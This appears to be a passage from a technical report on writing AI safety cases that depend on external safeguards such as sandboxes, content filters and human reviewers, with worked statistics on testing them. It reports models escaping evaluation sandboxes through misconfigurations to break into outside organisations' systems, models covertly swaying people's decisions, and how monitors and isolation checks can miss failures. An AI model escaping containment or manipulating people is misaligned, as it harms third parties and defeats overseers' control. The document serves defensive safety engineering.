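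DORA's register would still miss some of the dependencies in a safety case. Advisera's *Commission Implementing Regulation that supports DORA regulation*, a copy of the rules for the register's templates, defines a supply chain as a sequence of contracts, which leaves out public services such as traffic lights. A contract with a sandbox company is also not evidence that the sandbox is sealed.

DORA may affect the firm indirectly. If a bank uses the firm's agent for a critical function, the bank will need to know about the firm's subcontractors, and the firm can provide that information quickly if it keeps a good dependency record.

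### Cost, secrecy and stale records

The firm's graph has nine links between claims and suppliers, so its record needs nine rows, which one person could maintain. The suppliers' workload is a more serious objection. A host with 10,000 customers that spent two hours on each customer's questions would need about 20,000 hours, or roughly 11 people working full-time for a year. Schnurr warns that many broad requests could also delay answers to the legitimate ones. But most customers need the same facts, and a host can publish those once. Microsoft already publishes such facts for parts of its Azure filter, including that the filter fails open.

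Suppliers also have good reasons for secrecy. Details of a filter can help attackers, and a company may not want competitors to know whom it buys from. Schnurr suggests publishing harmless details, sharing more sensitive ones in confidence, and giving the most sensitive to a regulator or a trusted third party. For example, the host and the sandbox company could each give an auditor its list of suppliers, and the auditor could tell the firm only whether the lists overlap. If a supplier refuses, the firm should assume the lists overlap. The firm also needs to protect the finished record, which would show an attacker that breaking into the cloud company defeats three safety claims.

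The hardest objection to answer is that records go out of date. An old record could be worse than none if people trust it and stop asking questions. Before July 2026, a laboratory's record could have stated that its models had no internet access during tests and that Irregular maintained the isolation. Those entries would have been reassuring, but the useful one would have been the date the isolation was last tested, which an honest author might have had to leave blank. The blank would have given readers a reason to check, though it would not have cut off the models' internet access.

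Each row should have an expiry date, after which the firm treats the safeguard as untested. The date should depend on how quickly the safeguard can change. A week might be right for firewall rules that an engineer can edit in a minute, and a year for the notice period in a contract.

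## How a safety case should state an assumption about someone else's safeguard

The dependency record lists who maintains the data-analysis firm's sandbox and when somebody last tested it. The safety case has to link that entry to the claims that rely on it, so that a reader can see which claims fail if the entry is wrong. The common notations all have a place for such assumptions. The content of the assumption matters more than the choice of notation, since "the sandbox is secure" is unhelpful in any of them.

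### Where the notations put assumptions

In Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE), a diagram starts with the main claim and branches down through arguments and smaller claims until each branch reaches evidence. An author can also end a branch by marking a claim as an assumption. For example, the firm might support "the agent cannot reach outside systems" with two smaller claims. Its evidence that the firewall rules block outgoing connections is a copy of the rules. It has no evidence that the cloud company applies those rules as written, so it marks that claim as an assumption.

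The reasoning that connects claims can also contain assumptions. A CAE argument usually includes a side-claim, which explains why the smaller claims are enough to establish the larger one. If the firm argues that break-ins are rare because it has a filter, a sandbox and reviewers, it needs a side-claim that no single fault disables more than one of them. Someone who checks only the evidence at the bottom of the diagram would miss that assumption.

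Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) produces similar diagrams. Feakins and colleagues cite evidence from 2014 that three-quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case using it. GSN has one symbol for assumptions and another for context, and safety case writers attach both to the side of the claim they qualify. Context defines a term or describes the setting, such as a system the public uses through an API, whereas an assumption is a statement that could turn out to be false. The two are easy to confuse. If the firm writes "isolated test environment" as context, a claim about the sandbox company's work looks like a description of the setting, and a reviewer has less reason to question it.

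GSN also lets different organisations maintain separate parts of an argument, called modules. The sandbox company could keep a module with evidence that its firewall works, and the firm's diagram could refer to that module's conclusion as an "away goal". A contract records how a conclusion in one module meets a need in another. If the sandbox company withdrew its conclusion, software could detect that the firm's diagram referred to something that no longer existed. But if the company changed its firewall and forgot to update its module, neither diagram would change.

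Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) summarise Assurance 2.0, their stricter version of CAE, in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*. Every branch must end in evidence, an assumption, a reference to another finished case, or a residual risk, meaning a remaining danger that somebody has examined and accepted. The safety case's writers also look for defeaters and attach them to the diagram. They must then refute each one or accept it as a residual risk. For example, the firm can't currently refute the defeater "The sandbox company opens a connection in an emergency without telling us", because its contract allows this.

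Assurance 2.0 also separates what a piece of evidence measured from what the author wants to conclude. On 30 November, the firm's connection test could not reach an outside server. The firm wants to conclude that the sandbox is sealed in December, which requires that the test covered every way out and that nobody has changed the rules since. The firm would probably not have noticed these two assumptions if it had simply written "connection test passed" under the claim.

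To judge how strongly evidence supports a claim, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest measures such as

log [ P(E | C) / P(E | not C) ]

where C is the claim and E is the evidence. The fraction compares how likely the evidence is when the claim is true with how likely it is when the claim is false. Anthropic's prompts told its models that they had no internet access, and they would have contained the same words whether or not the environment was sealed. The fraction is therefore 1, its logarithm is 0, and the statement is no evidence of isolation at all. A supplier's letter of reassurance is little better if the supplier would send it either way.

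A connection test provides much stronger evidence. Suppose it always passes when the sandbox is sealed, and also passes 20% of the time when the sandbox is open, because it misses some routes. The fraction is then 1/0.2, or 5. If the firm had put the odds that the sandbox was sealed at 4 to 1, a pass would raise them to 20 to 1, a probability of about 95%.

### The assume-guarantee rule

Since the early 1980s, computer scientists have used a rule for combining components whose promises depend on each other. A component promises a guarantee, G, only if an assumption, A, holds. Whoever combines the components has to show that the others supply A:

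1. If A, then G.
2. A.
3. Therefore G.

In the firm's case, G is the claim that no program in the sandbox can reach any outside system except the model's host. The sandbox company can promise this only if several conditions hold.

| Condition | Who has to supply it |
|---|---|
| A₁: The firewall applies the rules as written | Cloud company |
| A₂: Nobody outside the sandbox company can change the rules | Cloud company |
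| A₃: The host's servers do not give the agent another way out | Model host |
| A₄: The firm adds no other route, such as a package server | The firm |

If any of these fails, the agent may be able to get online even though the sandbox company has kept its promise. The firm would then have an unsafe agent and perhaps no grounds for complaint against its supplier.

A₃ is easy to overlook because the agent can't work without its connection to the host. Some hosts offer a web search tool that runs on their own servers, and an agent that can't open a web page itself could use that tool to fetch it. OpenAI's models similarly got out of their environment through the package manager it was allowed to use.

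In *Constructing Safety Cases for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) give a similar example of deduction: if an AI system has no external network access, it can't leak sensitive data. They note that such reasoning is rigorous but needs stable premises. In Irregular's tests, the reasoning was valid but the premise was false.

The firm also needs to be more confident in each condition than it wants to be in the result. If it is 98% sure of each of the four, it can count on being only 92% sure that all four hold (1 − 4 × 0.02). This figure is a lower bound, whether or not the failures are independent. To be 99% sure that all four hold, the firm would need to be about 99.75% sure of each.

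Promises that depend on each other need particular care. Suppose the host promises that its filter will catch attacks if the firm restricts the agent's actions, and the firm promises that its restrictions will work, but only if the filter catches the attacks first. Both companies could keep their promises even if neither protection worked, so the promises don't establish that either does. Computer scientists can sometimes resolve this circularity by showing that both protections work at the start and that neither can fail before the other. Two companies will rarely be able to show that, so it is simpler for one of them to provide its protection unconditionally.

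### Conditional certificates

Engineers usually check such conditions once, before a system goes into use. In the early 2010s, Daniel Schneider and Mario Trapp of the Fraunhofer research organisation in Germany proposed conditional safety certificates for machines that connect to other companies' equipment after leaving the factory, such as tractors and the implements they pull. Each certificate lists several possible guarantees and the conditions for each, in a form that software can check. When two machines connect, the software works out which guarantees hold. If a condition later fails, the software falls back to a weaker guarantee.

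A certificate for the firm's sandbox might have three levels.

| What the software finds | What the agent may do |
|---|---|
| The firewall rules match the approved copy, and a connection test passed in the last 24 hours | Any job |
| The rules match, but the last passed test is between one and seven days old | Only jobs that a person has approved |
| The rules differ, the last test failed or is over a week old, or information is missing | Nothing |

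If the firm's software took missing information to mean that the safeguard was working, the certificate would stay valid whenever the monitoring broke. Azure already adds an error object to any response that its content filter didn't check. The firm's software could treat that error as a failed condition and withhold the response.

Lee and colleagues call this kind of claim "envelope-constrained", meaning that the system is safe within validated limits and moves to a safe state when it leaves them. Stopping is usually safe for the firm's agent, but it was much less safe for Waymo's cars in San Francisco, so whoever writes a certificate has to argue that the fallback is safe too.

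A certificate can check only the conditions someone put into it. If the firm forgot about the host's search tool, the software would keep approving jobs while the agent used the tool to get online.

### Rewriting "tests run in an isolated sandbox"

Suppose the firm tests each new version of its agent on the rented machines by asking it to attack simulated targets. Like the laboratories, it switches off the content filter for these tests, with its host's agreement. Its safety case covers the danger to outsiders in one sentence:

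> Tests run in an isolated sandbox.

Nobody could easily prove this wrong, because it doesn't define "isolated". A colleague might suggest a clearer version:

> The sandbox cannot connect to the internet.

This resembles an example that Lee and colleagues give of an "access-limited" claim. It is clearer, but it is also false, since the agent has to reach the model on the host's servers. Engineers who know this will read the sentence loosely, and a loose reading can excuse other connections too. The firm therefore needs to state the exception and say who enforces the rule:

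> The sandbox company blocks every outgoing connection except those to the model's host.

The firm can test this version. But it would stay in the safety case, looking just as convincing, if the sandbox company changed the firewall tomorrow. A reader also can't tell whether anyone has ever checked it, or what the firm would do if a check failed. The final version deals with those problems:

> While the firm tests its agent, programs on the test machines can reach no outside system except the model host's API, and the host's web search tool is off. The sandbox company maintains this boundary with firewall rule set 14, on machines it rents from the cloud company. The evidence is a copy of the rules and the firm's own connection test, which passed on 30 November 2026. The firm repeats the test every Monday. This statement expires at the end of 7 December 2026, or as soon as anyone changes the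 rules. Signs of failure are a successful connection to the firm's outside test server, an unexpected address in the network log, or a gap in the log. If any of these appears, the infrastructure lead stops all tests within 15 minutes, tells the sandbox company, and searches the logs back to the last passed test.

The expiry date is one week after the last test, so the statement lapses if a test is missed. The firm also needs the log, because a break-in like those in Irregular's tests could start and finish between two weekly tests. A gap in the log counts as a sign of failure, because a broken log would otherwise look the same as the log of a quiet network.

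The statement is long for a single assumption, but the firm's dependency record has nine rows, so nine statements of this length would fill about three pages, which seems reasonable. A company with hundreds of suppliers would have to reserve statements this long for the safeguards whose failure would do the most damage.

The safety case should also list the claims that rely on the statement. This table shows what happens to the firm's claims if the statement is false because the firewall has an open connection.

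| Claim | Effect |
|---|---|
| Testing the agent does not endanger outsiders | Fails, because the filter is off and little else stands in the way |
| Test scores show what the agent can do without the internet | Fails, because the agent may have looked up answers |
| Customers' jobs cannot reach outside systems | Fails if those jobs run under the same firewall rules |
| About 1 in 10,000 harmful requests gets through | Fails, because the figure becomes 1 in 100 |
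| The filter blocks most customers' requests for attacks | Still holds |
| The firm can stop a job within five minutes | Still holds, but stopping a job does not undo what it did outside |

The firm might easily have overlooked the test scores. An open connection could make the agent look more capable than it is offline, or less capable if it wasted hours attacking the wrong company. Either way, the firm would have to repeat the tests.

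If the statement merely expires, the same claims lose their support but may still be true. The firm should pause its tests until it has checked the sandbox, but it has no break-in to report.

### What published safety cases leave out

In a 2025 safety case, Google DeepMind argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro almost certainly can't cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers don't share. Part of the argument is that oversight designed for people would catch a misaligned model unless it was as stealthy as the most skilled humans.

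*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), by a team that Stephen Barrett supervised, found this assumption badly underspecified. The safety case does not define who reviews the model's work, who can approve it, how fast anyone can intervene or how to shut the model down. It covers "internal deployment" without specifying whether that means DeepMind or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. It also leaves unclear whether the assessed system includes the model's tools and whether the argument assumes that company systems are isolated from the outside world.

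The reviewers doubted the assumption as well as its wording. DeepMind's case includes the premise that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm. Two incidents that involved no stealth give some reason to doubt this. In 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. The CrowdStrike failure is especially relevant because customers had installed the software as a safeguard. DeepMind's own tests also give some reason for doubt, since models swayed people's decisions without detection 35% to 56% of the time.

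DeepMind limited its argument to the model's immediate successors within four months. The reviewers considered this limit too informal because it had no measurable conditions. They pointed out that the company would spend those months trying to improve some of the abilities that could undermine the argument, such as planning and situational awareness. They recommended that developers state which changes to a model or its deployment would invalidate the case.

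The reviewers judged the document by the standard for a deployment decision, although they couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used it to make one. Some of these omissions would be reasonable in a research paper. The reviewers also praised DeepMind for publishing an unusually explicit argument, and most developers have published less that outsiders can criticise.

The oversight in that safety case belongs to Google, so it isn't an external safeguard for DeepMind in the way Irregular's test environments were for the laboratories. It becomes a problem when someone else uses the model. Barrett and colleagues tried to reuse DeepMind's argument for a fictional robotics company, RobotCorp, and found that "a customer acquires the AI, not the oversight environment". RobotCorp also needed protection from much smaller harms. It wanted to avoid any death or a loss above $10 million, whereas DeepMind's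 case concerns severe harm, which the reviewers took to mean losses above $1 billion.

The team withdrew the assumption about oversight and replaced it with controls that RobotCorp would run itself. It kept the old assumption in the document, marked as withdrawn, so that later readers could see what had changed. It also listed what the new case relies on but does not assure:

- the AI agent as supplied
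- the internet and the wider network
- RobotCorp's corporate functions
- laws and regulators
- the person making the decision

The list is useful because it shows where RobotCorp's responsibility ends. But an entry like "the internet and the broader network" doesn't state an assumption that anyone could test or notice failing. RobotCorp would need to write down what it expects of the network, as in the sandbox example. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that drawing a system's boundary too narrowly can cause complex systems to fail, and a list like this could make a narrow boundary look deliberate.

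RobotCorp's treatment of updates is much better. The claim applies only to a particular model version, the software around it and its permissions. If any of these changes, the agent can only propose code, not add it to the product, until RobotCorp has validated the new version. Readers can therefore see what the claim depends on and what RobotCorp will do if that changes. The restriction works only if RobotCorp finds out about every update, and Lee and colleagues point out that outside companies may update models without notice.

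Barrett and colleagues recommend that AI developers supply "safety application conditions", as suppliers of railway equipment already do. These conditions resemble the assumptions that car-part suppliers write down for carmakers. A customer could use them directly as A in the assume-guarantee rule, rather than having to guess what to assume.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR (2025) used a more direct way to find hidden assumptions when it reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little risk of sabotage. Early in the review, METR gave Anthropic a checklist of the assumptions it expected the argument to depend on and asked Anthropic to confirm them. METR could not publish the answers with its review, so other readers had to trust that they were satisfactory. The firm could send its sandbox company a similar checklist.

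In its 2026 review of the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it found several of the supporting claims weak. It said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without major incidents. An early version of the model had broken into outside organisations' systems during Irregular's tests that January, but Anthropic did not discover this until August. METR's statement was about public use, so the break-in doesn't contradict it, but the delay shows that "no major incidents" can mean only that nobody has found one yet. A safety case that relies on a clean record should state who was looking for incidents and how.

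METR also reviewed a section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on whether AI could automate research. It agreed that the risk was very low but judged the report's evidence inadequate. One mistake was counting a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". A relying party makes the same mistake if it treats a supplier's silence as confirmation that nothing has changed. The section's limit was clear, though. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the section covered only Opus 4.6 and less capable models, so it did not apply to Claude Mythos Preview.

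Limits based on dates can also cause problems. Thezvi's blog post *Anthropic Risk Report* notes that Anthropic's August 2026 report covers events up to 15 July. Anthropic found the first signs of internet access in its cybersecurity tests on 23 July. Every report needs a cut-off, but a safety case should also have a rule for news that arrives between the cut-off and publication, because that news may invalidate an assumption.

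### What company frameworks and the EU Code require

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the published safety policies of 12 AI companies against 65 criteria. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%. The headline results don't grade stated assumptions separately, but they suggest that such statements would often be vague. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and most used phrases such as "as appropriate" for important actions. A promise to use "appropriate" isolation has the same defect as the firm's original sentence, because no test result would show that the company had broken it.

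The grades measure what companies have written, so a company with careful engineers but a vague policy would score badly. Policies also tend to be more general than a safety case for a particular system. But a customer or regulator may have only the policy to judge by.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, has a safety and security chapter under which a developer's report on a model must explain why the risks are acceptable and give the reasonably foreseeable conditions in which that explanation would no longer hold. If one of those conditions occurs, the developer should update the report. The Code is voluntary, and developers of the most powerful models can sign it to help show that they comply with the AI Act.

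This requirement is close to an expiry clause, and it is now clearly foreseeable that an outside evaluator could fail to isolate a test. But the requirement is general enough that a developer could write "if our safeguards become less effective", which wouldn't help anyone check those safeguards. Developers send these reports to the EU's AI Office, so customers may not see the conditions. The requirement also doesn't apply to a company like the data-analysis firm, which only builds a product on someone else's model.

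### Whether writing assumptions down helps

Some researchers think safety cases may do more harm than good. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whose criticism Feakins and colleagues discuss, argues that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects", meaning they make people reason worse, and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. Barrett and colleagues favour safety cases but share some of this concern. They warn that a case can be highly coherent because its writers left out awkward facts, and that AI tools can now produce convincing documents that nobody understands. For example, the firm could have a model write the whole sandbox statement in a minute, and the statement could include a date for a test that never took place.

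Feakins and colleagues reply that writing a good safety case is a way of gathering evidence, and that safety engineers have also long criticised "paper safety". This is a fair account of what safety cases are for, but it doesn't show that a company in a hurry to release a product will write a good one.

The RobotCorp exercise gives the reply some support. While writing and challenging the case, the team listed 18 defeaters. It dropped its original plan to deploy the agent and decided only whether to fund more controls and testing. But RobotCorp is fictional, so nobody there had a product to ship, and one member of the team had helped to invent Assurance 2.0. The review of DeepMind's case is better evidence because the document was real and the reviewers did not work for the company. They found serious gaps, which they could do only because the argument was published. The review took six people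 about four person-months, which is a lot of work to repeat for every release.

Anthropic's experience with Irregular supports the critics, because writing down that the models had no internet access did not lead anyone to check. DeepMind's reviewers set out to show that the case was wrong, but nobody seems to have had that job for the statement in Anthropic's prompts. Greenblatt's criticism therefore applies well to a sentence like "tests run in an isolated sandbox", which can reassure readers without giving them anything to check. The longer statement is easier to challenge, but someone still needs to be given that job. The firm could assign the weekly connection test to an engineer who doesn't report to the infrastructure lead, and let that engineer stop the agent's tests without asking permission.

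## Checking that an external safeguard still works

The data-analysis firm can't inspect the machines and staff behind most of its safeguards, but it can test how the safeguards behave. It can try to reach the internet from inside the sandbox, send harmful requests through the host's filter, and add made-up incidents to the logs its reviewers read. A safeguard can pass any of these tests and still be failing in a way the test doesn't cover.

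### Connection tests

Before each run, a small program inside the sandbox tries to contact a server that the firm keeps on the open internet. If it gets through, the run doesn't start.

The program should try several routes, including the lookups that turn a website's name into a numerical address, any package server the agent uses, and the host's web search tool. A firewall that blocks web pages may still allow those lookups, and software can hide outgoing data in them.

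This test passes when a connection fails, so it also passes if the firm's outside server is down, even if the sandbox blocks nothing. To avoid this, the firm can run the same program at the same time on an ordinary office computer, and count the sandbox's result only if the office computer connects.

Passing a test shows only that the safeguard worked at that moment. A run can last more than a day, long enough for somebody to change a firewall rule, so the program should repeat the test throughout the run.

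Connection tests miss routes that nobody thought to try. OpenAI's sealed environments might well have passed one, because the models got out through flaws in a package manager that they were allowed to use. Anthropic now asks its outside evaluators for a more demanding test, in which the model examines the sandbox's configuration for weaknesses and then tries to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. People supervise closely, and the sandbox has no internet access and ideally sits inside a second sandbox. Anthropic wants evaluators to do this at length, which makes rare escapes easier to detect. A model that escapes once in 1,000 attempts on average has about a 1% chance of escaping in ten trials, but a 95% chance of escaping at least once in 3,000.

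Network monitoring can catch a route that the tests missed, but only after something uses it. In July, the security team at the British institute AISI noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems. The team contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, but by then agents had already acted against real people.

### Test prompts for a filter

Suppose the host's filter normally blocks 95% of the firm's test prompts, and the firm wants to know if that falls to 85%. It wants an 80% chance of noticing the fall (the test's power) and a false alarm no more than 5% of the time. The usual approximation for the number of prompts is

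n = [ (1.645 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁) ]²

where p₀ is the old blocking rate and p₁ the new one. The 1.645 comes from the 5% limit on false alarms and the 0.842 from the 80% power. With p₀ = 0.95 and p₁ = 0.85, n is about 44.

The approximation slightly underestimates the number of prompts needed. If the firm sends 44 prompts and raises an alarm when five or more get through, it will notice the fall 81% of the time, but it will also raise a false alarm 7% of the time. To keep false alarms under 5%, it needs to send 52 prompts and raise the alarm when six or more get through. Detecting smaller falls takes many more prompts, about 150 for a fall to 90% and about 820 for a fall to 93%.

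These numbers also apply only if the firm knows the old rate well. If the 95% came from an equally small test, the firm needs about 110 prompts in each test to compare the two results fairly.

A complete outage is much easier to detect. If a working filter's misses are independent, it will let three test prompts in a row through only once in 8,000 tries, so the firm can send three every few minutes to detect an outage quickly. An intermittent fault needs the larger test. If Cloudflare's fault in October affected one request in five, a single test prompt would usually have missed it, but a set of 52 would almost certainly have detected it.

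The test prompts have to go through the agent, as customers' requests do, because some Azure users found that a filter attached to a model never triggered when an agent called the model. The firm also has to count the filter's blocks separately from the model's own refusals. The prompts should do no damage if they succeed, such as requests to attack a dummy machine the firm owns. AISI has published principles for measuring safeguards against misuse, with a template for developers to fill in.

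### Why old prompts keep passing

A filter can keep scoring well on a fixed set of test prompts while blocking a smaller share of real attacks, because attackers change their methods. Suppose the filter blocks 95% of familiar attacks but only 50% of a new kind, and the new kind grows to 40% of all attacks. The filter then blocks 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 77%, of attacks, but the firm's test still shows 95% because it contains only familiar ones.

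The host may also train the filter on the firm's test prompts without meaning to. If it retrains the filter on suspicious requests from customers, those requests will include the firm's 52 prompts, and the filter will become very good at recognising those prompts in particular.

Fixed prompts are still useful because if the same text gets a different result, the filter has either changed or behaves inconsistently. Researchers used fixed text to show how much Perspective's toxicity scores had shifted. The firm can send one fixed set of prompts and one fresh set. If results fall on both, the filter has probably changed. If they fall only on the fresh set, attackers may have switched to new methods, or the firm may have written harder prompts that week.

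### What a clean record supports

If a safeguard fails a fraction p of the time, the chance that it passes n independent tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance is 5% when p is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So after n tests without a failure, the firm can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. To show at that confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, the firm needs about 3,000 tests without a failure, or about 4,700 tests in total if the safeguard fails one of them.

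Testing a filter with 3,000 prompts might take an afternoon, but the results support a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 only for requests like those in the test. For the sandbox, a year of weekly passes shows only that it was open in fewer than about 6% of weeks, and supporting 1 in 1,000 would take 58 years. The firm can't get around this by running 3,000 connection tests in one afternoon, because all of them would check the same firewall rules. They would show that the rules were sound that afternoon but give very little evidence of how often someone changes them.

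This is a good reason to test the sandbox before every run. The firm then has direct evidence about the run it is starting, rather than an inference from a long record. If testing that often isn't practical, the firm can use the λT/2 formula to estimate how much protection it loses by testing less.

### Planted cases, live signals and notices

The firm can test the review contractor by planting bad cases. If the reviewers normally catch 80% of bad cases, the firm needs to plant about 29 to notice a fall to 60%, with an alarm when the reviewers miss ten or more. If it plants that many each week, each of the contractor's 10 reviewers gets about three, so the firm can judge the team every week but needs ten weeks to judge any one reviewer with the same confidence.

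If the firm plants a test case directly in the review queue, it tests only the reviewer. Planting the case in the agent's logs also tests the software that flags suspicious activity, the log extract on the reviewer's screen and the telephone number the reviewer calls. Neither method shows how the reviewers would handle an attack unlike any the firm has invented.

A live signal shows that a safeguard is running. Antivirus companies have agreed on a harmless file, called the EICAR test file, that their products report as if it were a virus. A customer can copy it onto a computer to see whether the antivirus software responds. Hosts could agree on a similar phrase for content filters, so that customers could check them without writing anything harmful. But a filter could recognise the phrase and still miss half of all real attacks, just as a firewall can report that it is running when its rules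 allow everything through.

As with the sandbox certificate, the firm's software should treat a missing signal as a failure.

The firm can learn things from notices of change that no test would find in time, such as the supplier's plan to replace the filter next month. But the supplier can't give notice of changes it doesn't know about, which include most accidents. For example, Irregular could not have warned anyone in January that a connection was open, because it didn't know.

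Notices also tend to stop at the supplier's direct customers. A fourth laboratory, Google, has confirmed that its Gemini model broke into three companies' systems in May during Irregular's tests. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular told the developers concerned in late July, but Google confirmed the break-ins only in September. A company that relied on Gemini's test results would not have learned until then that something had gone wrong with the tests.

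### What Anthropic requires of evaluators

On 31 August, Anthropic published practices that it has asked every outside organisation to follow when testing its unreleased models with reduced safeguards against hacking. The main ones are:

- The test runs in a sandbox with no internet access by default. The only outside connection is to the model's API, and the evaluator verifies this before every evaluation.
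- The prompt sets out the permitted targets, actions and network boundaries as instructions.
- The evaluator confirms that the task is solvable.
- A monitor that knows the scope of the exercise watches the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic. If the model leaves that scope, the monitor alerts a person and ends the run.

The tasks also have to be solvable. If the target is offline or the flag is missing, a persistent model will look for another way to finish, possibly outside the test.

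These practices would probably have prevented the incidents. Anthropic has resumed outside hacking tests on these terms and follows the same practices itself. It has reason to, because it searched its own recent evaluations and found various sandbox misconfigurations that models had used, though none led to a break-in elsewhere. But the published list doesn't require Anthropic to see the results of the isolation check or anyone to test the monitor.

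Irregular promised in August to publish a white paper on best practice. According to EconoTimes, Irregular was still preparing the paper as of 3 November and had not announced a publication date. Irregular has said evaluators should systematically recheck each test before running it.

Three US agencies, NIST, NSA and CISA, list ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test advanced agents in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, calls it the federal government's most detailed cybersecurity guidance on sandboxes for AI tests. The agencies tell operators to attack their own controls before relying on them, and to expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations frequently. They also define a near-miss as an event that caused no incident but created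 a foreseeable risk of one. An open connection found in testing before any agent uses it would seem to qualify, so a firm following this guidance would record it.

Australia's government followed on 12 November with *Securing AI testing environments*, which warns against relying only on prompts or the model's built-in safeguards. It also tells organisations to test their emergency shutdown. The data-analysis firm claims it can stop a job within five minutes, and it could check this by timing how long it takes to stop one.

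None of this is yet a binding standard. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) describes work that could later inform formal standards but says the institute isn't seeking to impose requirements. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users as future work (SI, for "super intelligence", is the US government's term for advanced AI). For now, Anthropic's practices may have more force than any government's, because an evaluator that rejects them risks losing the work.

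### Letting test results change the safety case

In a dynamic safety case, software links each claim to the tests that support it and updates the claim's status when a result arrives, whereas an ordinary safety case stays the same after a failed test until somebody edits it. Carmen Cârlan and colleagues proposed dynamic safety cases for advanced AI in 2024, borrowing from work on self-driving cars. Lee and colleagues also want claims linked to live measurements, because a supplier's update can invalidate evidence that was sound when it was collected.

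Suppose Monday's connection test reaches the outside server. The software marks the claim "the agent cannot reach outside systems" as false, along with every claim that depends on it, including the estimate that 1 in 10,000 harmful requests succeeds. If the test didn't run, the software marks those claims as unsupported. The engineer on duty can then see which claims the firm can no longer make about its product.

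The measurements that drive these changes are called safety performance indicators, a term from UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous products such as self-driving vehicles. Each indicator has a threshold and is tied to a particular claim. Crossing the threshold puts the claim in doubt, even if nobody has been hurt. The firm might use these indicators.

| Claim | Indicator | The claim loses its support when |
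|---|---|---|
| The agent cannot reach outside systems | Attempts to contact the firm's outside server | One succeeds, or the test does not run |
| The filter blocks 95% of requests for attacks | Misses among 52 test prompts | Six or more get through |
| Someone reviews suspicious activity the same day | Age of the oldest flag in the queue | It passes 24 hours |
| Reviewers catch 80% of real problems | Misses among 29 planted cases | Ten or more go unnoticed |

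The last two need each other, because rushed reviewers can keep the queue short while missing more of the planted cases.

The best indicators directly measure whether an assumption still holds, because they give the earliest warning. During the San Francisco blackout, Waymo could have used a count of dark traffic signals to spot the problem hours before its cars' requests for help surged, leaving time to add staff or withdraw cars.

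A dynamic safety case can't repair a bad argument. Cârlan and colleagues acknowledge that the original case has to be correct.

### Responding to a failed check

The firm should decide in advance what it will do when a check fails. It has four options.

A firm can pause work that depends on an external safeguard when that safeguard fails. After the incidents in Irregular's tests, Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models and, briefly, its own hacking tests. It also paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, then brought them back in stages, leaving some paused until someone could review them by hand. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes a similar sequence, in which the institute paused only its highest-risk hacking tests and resumed most of its work about two months later. By then it had tightened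 its internet controls, added live monitoring and reconsidered how it designs its tests. Both organisations tied their restart to specific changes. The firm should likewise require a passed test before it resumes, because a supplier's message that the fault is fixed doesn't prove that it is.

One option is to restrict the agent, for example by allowing only jobs that a person has approved. This works if the restriction makes up for the missing safeguard. Human approval can reasonably replace a filter on customers' requests, but it does little about an open connection if the agent misbehaves halfway through an approved job.

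If an external safeguard fails, the firm using it can switch to another. The replacement has to be ready and tested, or the firm may discover only then that it stopped working months ago. Sending a small share of ordinary traffic through the replacement every day would reveal such a failure sooner. The replacement also mustn't be vulnerable to whatever disabled the first safeguard, such as an outage at a data centre they both use.

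The firm can instead continue and record that it has accepted the risk. Suppose the filter's blocking rate falls to 88%, and the host needs five days to investigate. If the sandbox and reviewers still work as first described, the share of harmful requests that succeed rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 4,200. The firm might reasonably accept that for five days. The record should include who made the decision, the reason, the new estimate, and an end date. Without an end date, the decision can outlast the conditions that justified it, as AISI's acceptance of internet access did.

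### When refusing also does harm

If the data-analysis firm's agent stops when its safeguard fails, the firm mostly loses money, so the agent should fail closed. The decision is harder for other services. Suppose a health service uses a model to answer patients' messages at night and a hosted filter to block dangerous medical advice. The filter fails for an hour, during which 600 people write in.

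Suppose 600 people each ask an AI service one question while its external filter is down. If one unfiltered answer in 2,000 would seriously harm someone, staying open would harm 0.3 people on average. If one person in 500 has an emergency and would be harmed by waiting until morning after the service turned them away, closing would harm 1.2. These figures are invented, but shutting down a service that people use in emergencies can be more dangerous than keeping it open.

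Sending everyone to a nurse by telephone would take 50 nurses if 600 patients call in an hour and each call takes five minutes. Like Waymo's hotline, this fallback would be overwhelmed because everybody needed it at once. A better plan is to keep the service running but replace the model, which depended on the filter, with fixed questions about urgent symptoms. If those questions pick out 5% of patients, including nine in ten of the emergencies, three nurses can handle the calls, and the expected harm falls to about 0.12 people.

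Japan AISI, the Japanese government's AI safety institute, warns that an organisation that can't tell how far an incident reaches may suspend its whole system unnecessarily. A dependency record helps avoid this by showing which jobs need the failed safeguard and which can continue.

### Too many alarms

Every statistical test produces false alarms. The firm's filter test raises one about 4.5% of the time, or roughly twice a year if the firm tests weekly. A company with 50 such tests would get more than two a week, and its staff might start to ignore them.

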